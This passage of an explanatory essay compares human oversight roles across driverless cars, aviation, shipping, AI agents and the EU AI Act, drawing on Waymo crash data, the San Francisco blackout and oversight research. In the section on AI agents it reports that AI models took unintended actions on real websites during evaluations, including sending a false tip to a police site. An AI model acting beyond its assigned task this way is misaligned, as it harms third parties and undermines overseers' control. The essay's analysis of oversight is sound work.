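| Exception handler | Remote staff and roadside crews | Both pilots, once the second is awake | Shore staff, or a crew sent out | The client |
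| Goal setter | Passenger and company | Airline | Shipping company | The client |
| Answerable party | The company | Captain and airline | Shipping company | Whoever put the agent to work |

Software drove the Uber test car in Tempe while a human monitored it. A driverless taxi has no human monitor, so its safety doesn't depend on someone staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

### The case against full autonomy

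Bradshaw and colleagues give three main reasons for rejecting the idea that full autonomy, meaning complete independence and self-sufficiency, is both possible and always desirable.

No machine can perform competently in every task and situation, and no person can either. Even a Navy SEAL, who seems highly autonomous, depends on the rest of the team and on the wider Navy.

Machines still have limits in 2026, but they can do much more than they used to. Bradshaw and colleagues expected even the brightest machines to remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future. That prediction now looks wrong, since a single model can write software, diagnose written medical cases and complete many freelance projects. A machine's remaining limits are a reason to keep a person only if the person would do better where the machine falls short and would have time to act.

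Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that automation changes work instead of merely replacing labour. Someone whose household robot does a chore has to set the robot's goals, check its progress and correct it. In larger systems, people may have more activities to track, new skills to learn and new kinds of error to handle. The engineers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call a related pattern the "law of stretched systems": organisations use any improvement to do more work at a faster pace, so people's workload doesn't fall as expected.

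This premise describes today's machines well, but it is a poor guide to how many people they need. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo also needs depot staff, roadside crews and emergency specialists, but it needs far less driving labour because it doesn't put a driver in every car.

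The remaining premise, and the strongest of the three today, is that machines operate among people and so have to coordinate with them. Bradshaw and colleagues ask what could be more troublesome in fast-moving group work than a colleague who performs tasks perfectly alone but can't coordinate with anyone. The office agent that was excellent at debugging but shared a colleague's unfinished poster fits that description closely.

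However, a machine can sometimes do the coordinating itself. A driverless car gives way to pedestrians and takes its turn at junctions without asking anyone. The need also varies with the setting. Bradshaw and colleagues mention NASA's Remote Agent, software designed to direct distant spacecraft without people because signals from Earth would arrive too late. They also accept that removing people can make sense in some factory jobs.

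Together, the premises show that no machine can do everything everywhere without involving anyone, but not that a particular machine needs an operator or a monitor. A taxi company doesn't need full autonomy in this sense, as long as its cars can drive where they operate and stop safely when they can't continue.

### The crash record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best evidence that removing an operator can improve safety. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars are SAE Level 4, which means they need no human supervision within set conditions.

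*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the newest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, covers 56.7 million miles without a driver up to January 2025. Its benchmark came from police-reported crashes and mileage for human drivers, matched by type of vehicle, type of road and location. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury.

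The study also divided crashes into 11 types. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving cyclists, motorcyclists, pedestrians or a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent, and Waymo was not significantly worse on any type.

Waymo's cars work at different hours from the average driver, which could distort such comparisons. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study of 127 million miles up to September 2025, adjusted the benchmark for this. Human crash rates were highest between midnight and 4 a.m., when they were two to six times the average, depending on the outcome and whether it was a weekend. Waymo drove more than its share of miles at risky times and in risky places. Compared with people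 driving at the same times and in the same places, its cars had:

- 82% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%)
- 86% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (80% to 93%)
- 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%)

Waymo also publishes running totals, which had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The table compares its injury crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

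| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a car has limited control over whether another vehicle hits it from behind. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) support this explanation in *Rise of the machines*, where they found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

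That study also matters because its researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and not for Waymo. They read the reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% met that standard, because companies also had to report trivial incidents such as a scraped undercarriage.

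Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 59% to 75%, which accounts for chance but not for mistakes in classifying the reports. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, based on relatively little driving. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

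Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers even without a correction for crashes that people fail to report. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, so it raises the human benchmark to 3.77 per million miles. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

More importantly, the benchmark in Waymo's running totals excludes motorways, and even 271 million miles are too few for a firm comparison of deaths alone, because American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A sober driver with good automatic braking would be harder to beat.

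Most of the evidence also concerns one company. Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across every company that files federal reports. If one type of crash falls more than crashes overall, its share of the total shrinks. The results agree with the reductions in junction and single-vehicle crashes in the Waymo research. But the mix of crash types can't show whether a company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

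### The people who help driverless cars

All of these figures describe cars with remote staff on call. The crash record therefore supports removing the driver, but it can't show how safe the cars would be without remote staff.

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions that the cars send when the software can't resolve a situation. The software can use or reject their advice, and the assistants don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. There are 70 assistants for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each, which is too many for one person to monitor at once.

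Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need this help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a 2026 inquiry into seven companies, all of which refused to disclose the rate. The rate matters because a car that needs help once a month is much more self-sufficient than one that needs it on every trip, even if both have the same crash record.

Remote help is sometimes valuable in ways that have little to do with driving. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. The student had minor injuries.

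An assistant can also make a car less safe. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The NTSB reports that the assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The local school district had reported several other cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, so the assistant's error doesn't show that the software is safe.

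The senator's office fairly points out that companies had promised their software would ignore dangerous advice, and in this incident it did not. The office also links the case to its concerns about overseas staff, who make up half of Waymo's remote workforce, have a slower connection and may not have an American driving licence. The remote assistant in this case was in Michigan, so distance is an unlikely explanation.

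Connection delays matter a great deal when someone is steering remotely, which Tesla told the senator's office its staff can do at up to 10 mph. They matter less for Waymo's question-and-answer system, where the one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 from those abroad. A stationary car can easily wait an extra tenth of a second, though it can't always wait several minutes.

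### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog.

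Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a fuller account. The cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to fetch it after the rest. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

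*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

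A remote team that is normally large enough can suddenly fall behind. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That is 25 hours of work every hour, which keeps 25 of the 70 assistants busy. If a blackout then makes 800 of the cars send a request every five minutes, those cars create 80 hours of work every hour and the other 2,200 create about 18. The total of about 98 hours is more than 70 people can handle, so the queue grows until the blackout ends or the company takes cars off the road.

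A blackout may confuse thousands of human drivers, but each can deal with their own junction, and one driver's confusion doesn't slow down another's decision. Having a shared centre handle exceptions for driverless cars saves labour because the cars rarely all need help at once, but when they do, the centre can't keep up.

The roboticist Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, though the software's rules for requesting confirmation created the demand for confirmations. Waymo says it adopted those rules out of caution early in its deployment and is now changing them to suit a larger fleet. This roughly fits the law of stretched systems, because the company expanded its service until a procedure that had worked in smaller outages no longer did.

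It is also debatable whether a car that waits in traffic for an answer is Level 4. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, accepts that label if the car keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping state while it waits, but he has been asking SAE International for four years to set a minimum standard for such a state. A car that stops in a lane in front of a fire station, for example, could block fire engines even if its passengers are safe.

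Waymo has since begun sending its cars data on area-wide power outages, which should cut the number of requests, and has set up alerts for sudden surges in requests. Reducing demand is probably a better fix than hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year. But it means cars will cross more junctions with failed traffic lights without human confirmation, so the company should check whether this leads to more crashes.

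Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the stoppage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff. California had already passed a law that, from July 2026, requires operators to have a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. Regulators could also require companies to rehearse a blackout and publish how long their cars waited.

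### Fewer pilots and empty ships

Airlines would like to fly with fewer pilots in the cockpit, at least during the cruise on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two ways to do this. In "extended minimum-crew operations", two pilots handle take-off and landing but take turns resting during the cruise, leaving one in charge. In "single-pilot operations", one pilot flies the whole way.

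The study, published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits nobody could sufficiently show that the less drastic version was as safe as flying with two pilots. A lone pilot may fall ill or fall asleep, has nobody to catch mistakes, and needs to use the toilet. A colleague woken in an emergency may be too groggy to help at first. EASA has since turned to "smart cockpit" technology, which would first have to be proven with two pilots on duty.

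This doesn't contradict the evidence on driverless cars. The airline proposal removes the second pilot's cross-checks but keeps a person to monitor the flight, with less company and less to do. Unlike a car, an aircraft at cruising altitude can't stop and wait for help.

Airline safety is also much harder to measure than the safety of driverless cars. If an airline flies *n* times without a fatal accident, the 95% upper limit on its fatal accident rate is about 3/*n*. If two-pilot flights have one fatal accident in five million, showing that a new arrangement is no worse would take about 15 million flights without a fatal accident. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, in which human drivers would be expected to have about 15 injury crashes, so a large difference shows up within weeks. Aviation regulators have to rely much more on simulators and on analysing what could go wrong.

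Ships are in some ways better suited to remote operation. They move slowly, and on the open sea a person on shore may have many minutes to respond. But that person can't feel the ship roll or smell smoke, and without a crew, nobody is on board to repair an engine or fight a fire.

Having people on the bridge does not guarantee safety either. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) discusses the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad, which hit a tanker in 2018, apparently after its bridge team settled on a mistaken view of the situation. In 2017 the American destroyer Fitzgerald failed to give way to a container ship after poor communication between its bridge and combat information centre. A shore centre could make such mistakes less likely by showing everyone the same information, or more likely by adding another group that has to stay in contact.

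Josten reviewed 51 publications on how teams in remote maritime work and similar fields keep track of what is happening. In these publications, researchers increasingly treat awareness as something people and equipment maintain together by exchanging information, rather than something in one operator's head. Josten calls for long-term studies and tests of specific changes in real operations. Until those are done, remote shipping has no evidence comparable to the crash record of driverless cars.

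### AI agents that work alone

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid work AI agents can complete without help. The agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, and their score is the percentage of projects in which the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for two other recent models.

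This is rapid progress in the operator's role. People still fill the other roles, with a client writing the brief and evaluators deciding whether the work is good enough. The index also leaves out jobs that depend on talking to the client or working in a team, where Bradshaw and colleagues' point about coordination would matter most.

Whether such an agent is useful depends on the cost of checking its work. Suppose that a professional charges £600 for a project and an agent's attempt costs £20. A client who tries the agent first pays £20 plus the cost of checking, and pays the professional as well if the attempt fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *s*, this saves money on average when:

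**cost of checking < 600*s* − 20**

At 41.3% the client can spend up to about £228 on checking. At 21% the limit is £106. At 2.5% the limit is −£5, so the agent isn't worth trying even if checking is free. The calculation assumes that the client can recognise bad work and tolerate the delay.

An agent can also do harm outside its assigned job, which the score doesn't count. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including sending a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

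Waymo's cars sent requests when they were unsure, but an exception handler can't help an agent that doesn't recognise it has reached an exception. An agent working alone therefore also needs technical limits on what it can access, and logs that a person or another program checks soon afterwards.

### When the law requires a human

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

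- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Under the EU AI Act, the oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Cars, aircraft and ships mostly fall under separate safety laws.

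These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Under amendments agreed in 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The legal scholar Ben Green disputes the idea behind such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring oversight can also make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency can point to the official who approves each decision, and that official becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

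Article 14 avoids part of this objection because it puts duties on designers and names automation bias as a problem. But telling people about a bias doesn't necessarily protect them from it, and a clear display and a stop button won't prevent approval fatigue.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start. He doesn't propose simply removing the human. His requirements are a better test than asking whether somebody is nominally in charge, but they are more expensive to meet. A small town council might struggle to run the necessary experiments, so national regulators would probably have to do some of them.

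Laws could also be more specific about which role a person should fill. Someone who hears a rejected applicant's appeal is an exception handler. They have a particular case to review, an applicant who can point out what the system got wrong, and a reason to look closely. People are much better suited to that than to monitoring thousands of mostly correct decisions.

### When removing the human helps

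Whether removing the human is safe and whether it is useful are separate questions. During the San Francisco blackout, stopping was often safe for a car's own passengers, but it made the taxi useless and could endanger someone waiting for an ambulance. Removing a pilot could make flying cheaper even if it also made flying more dangerous.

For safety, the effect of removing a monitor depends on the errors they add as well as those they catch. Suppose that a machine makes the wrong decision with probability *m*, the monitor corrects a share *c* of those errors, and the monitor wrongly overrides a correct decision with probability *w*. The chance of a wrong final decision is:

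- **With the monitor:** *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*w*
- **Without the monitor:** *m*

Removing the monitor is safer when (1 − *m*)*w* is greater than *mc*, where *m* is the machine's error rate, *w* is the share of its correct decisions that the monitor wrongly overrides, and *c* is the share of its errors that the monitor catches. If the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions and the monitor catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides one in 1,000 correct decisions, the system makes about 1.6 errors per 1,000 decisions with the monitor and 1 without. If the monitor wrongly overrides only one in 10,000, the system makes about 0.7 errors per 1,000 decisions with the monitor. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful, so a monitor who catches the few catastrophic ones may be worth keeping even in the first case.

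Removing the human is also safer if the machine can reach a safe state alone, recognises when it needs help and rarely has to compete with the rest of its fleet for that help. A car on a quiet street can reach a safe state alone, unlike an airliner over the Atlantic. If an action is hard to undo, someone needs to be able to stop it beforehand, because finding it in a log afterwards won't help much.

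A machine is more useful without an operator if it finishes the whole job and checking the result takes less effort than doing the work. Removing the operator tends to make the machine less useful when the goal is vague or keeps changing, because the operator was also working out what the client wanted. An agent can ask the client questions instead, but the client then has to spend time answering them.

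Any estimate of the savings from removing a human driver should include the work that passes to people outside the company. San Francisco officials told Waymo that the city was not responsible for moving its stalled cars, and the company agreed. When firefighters have to move a robotaxi, the operator still saves the cost of a driver, while the city pays for the fire crew's time.
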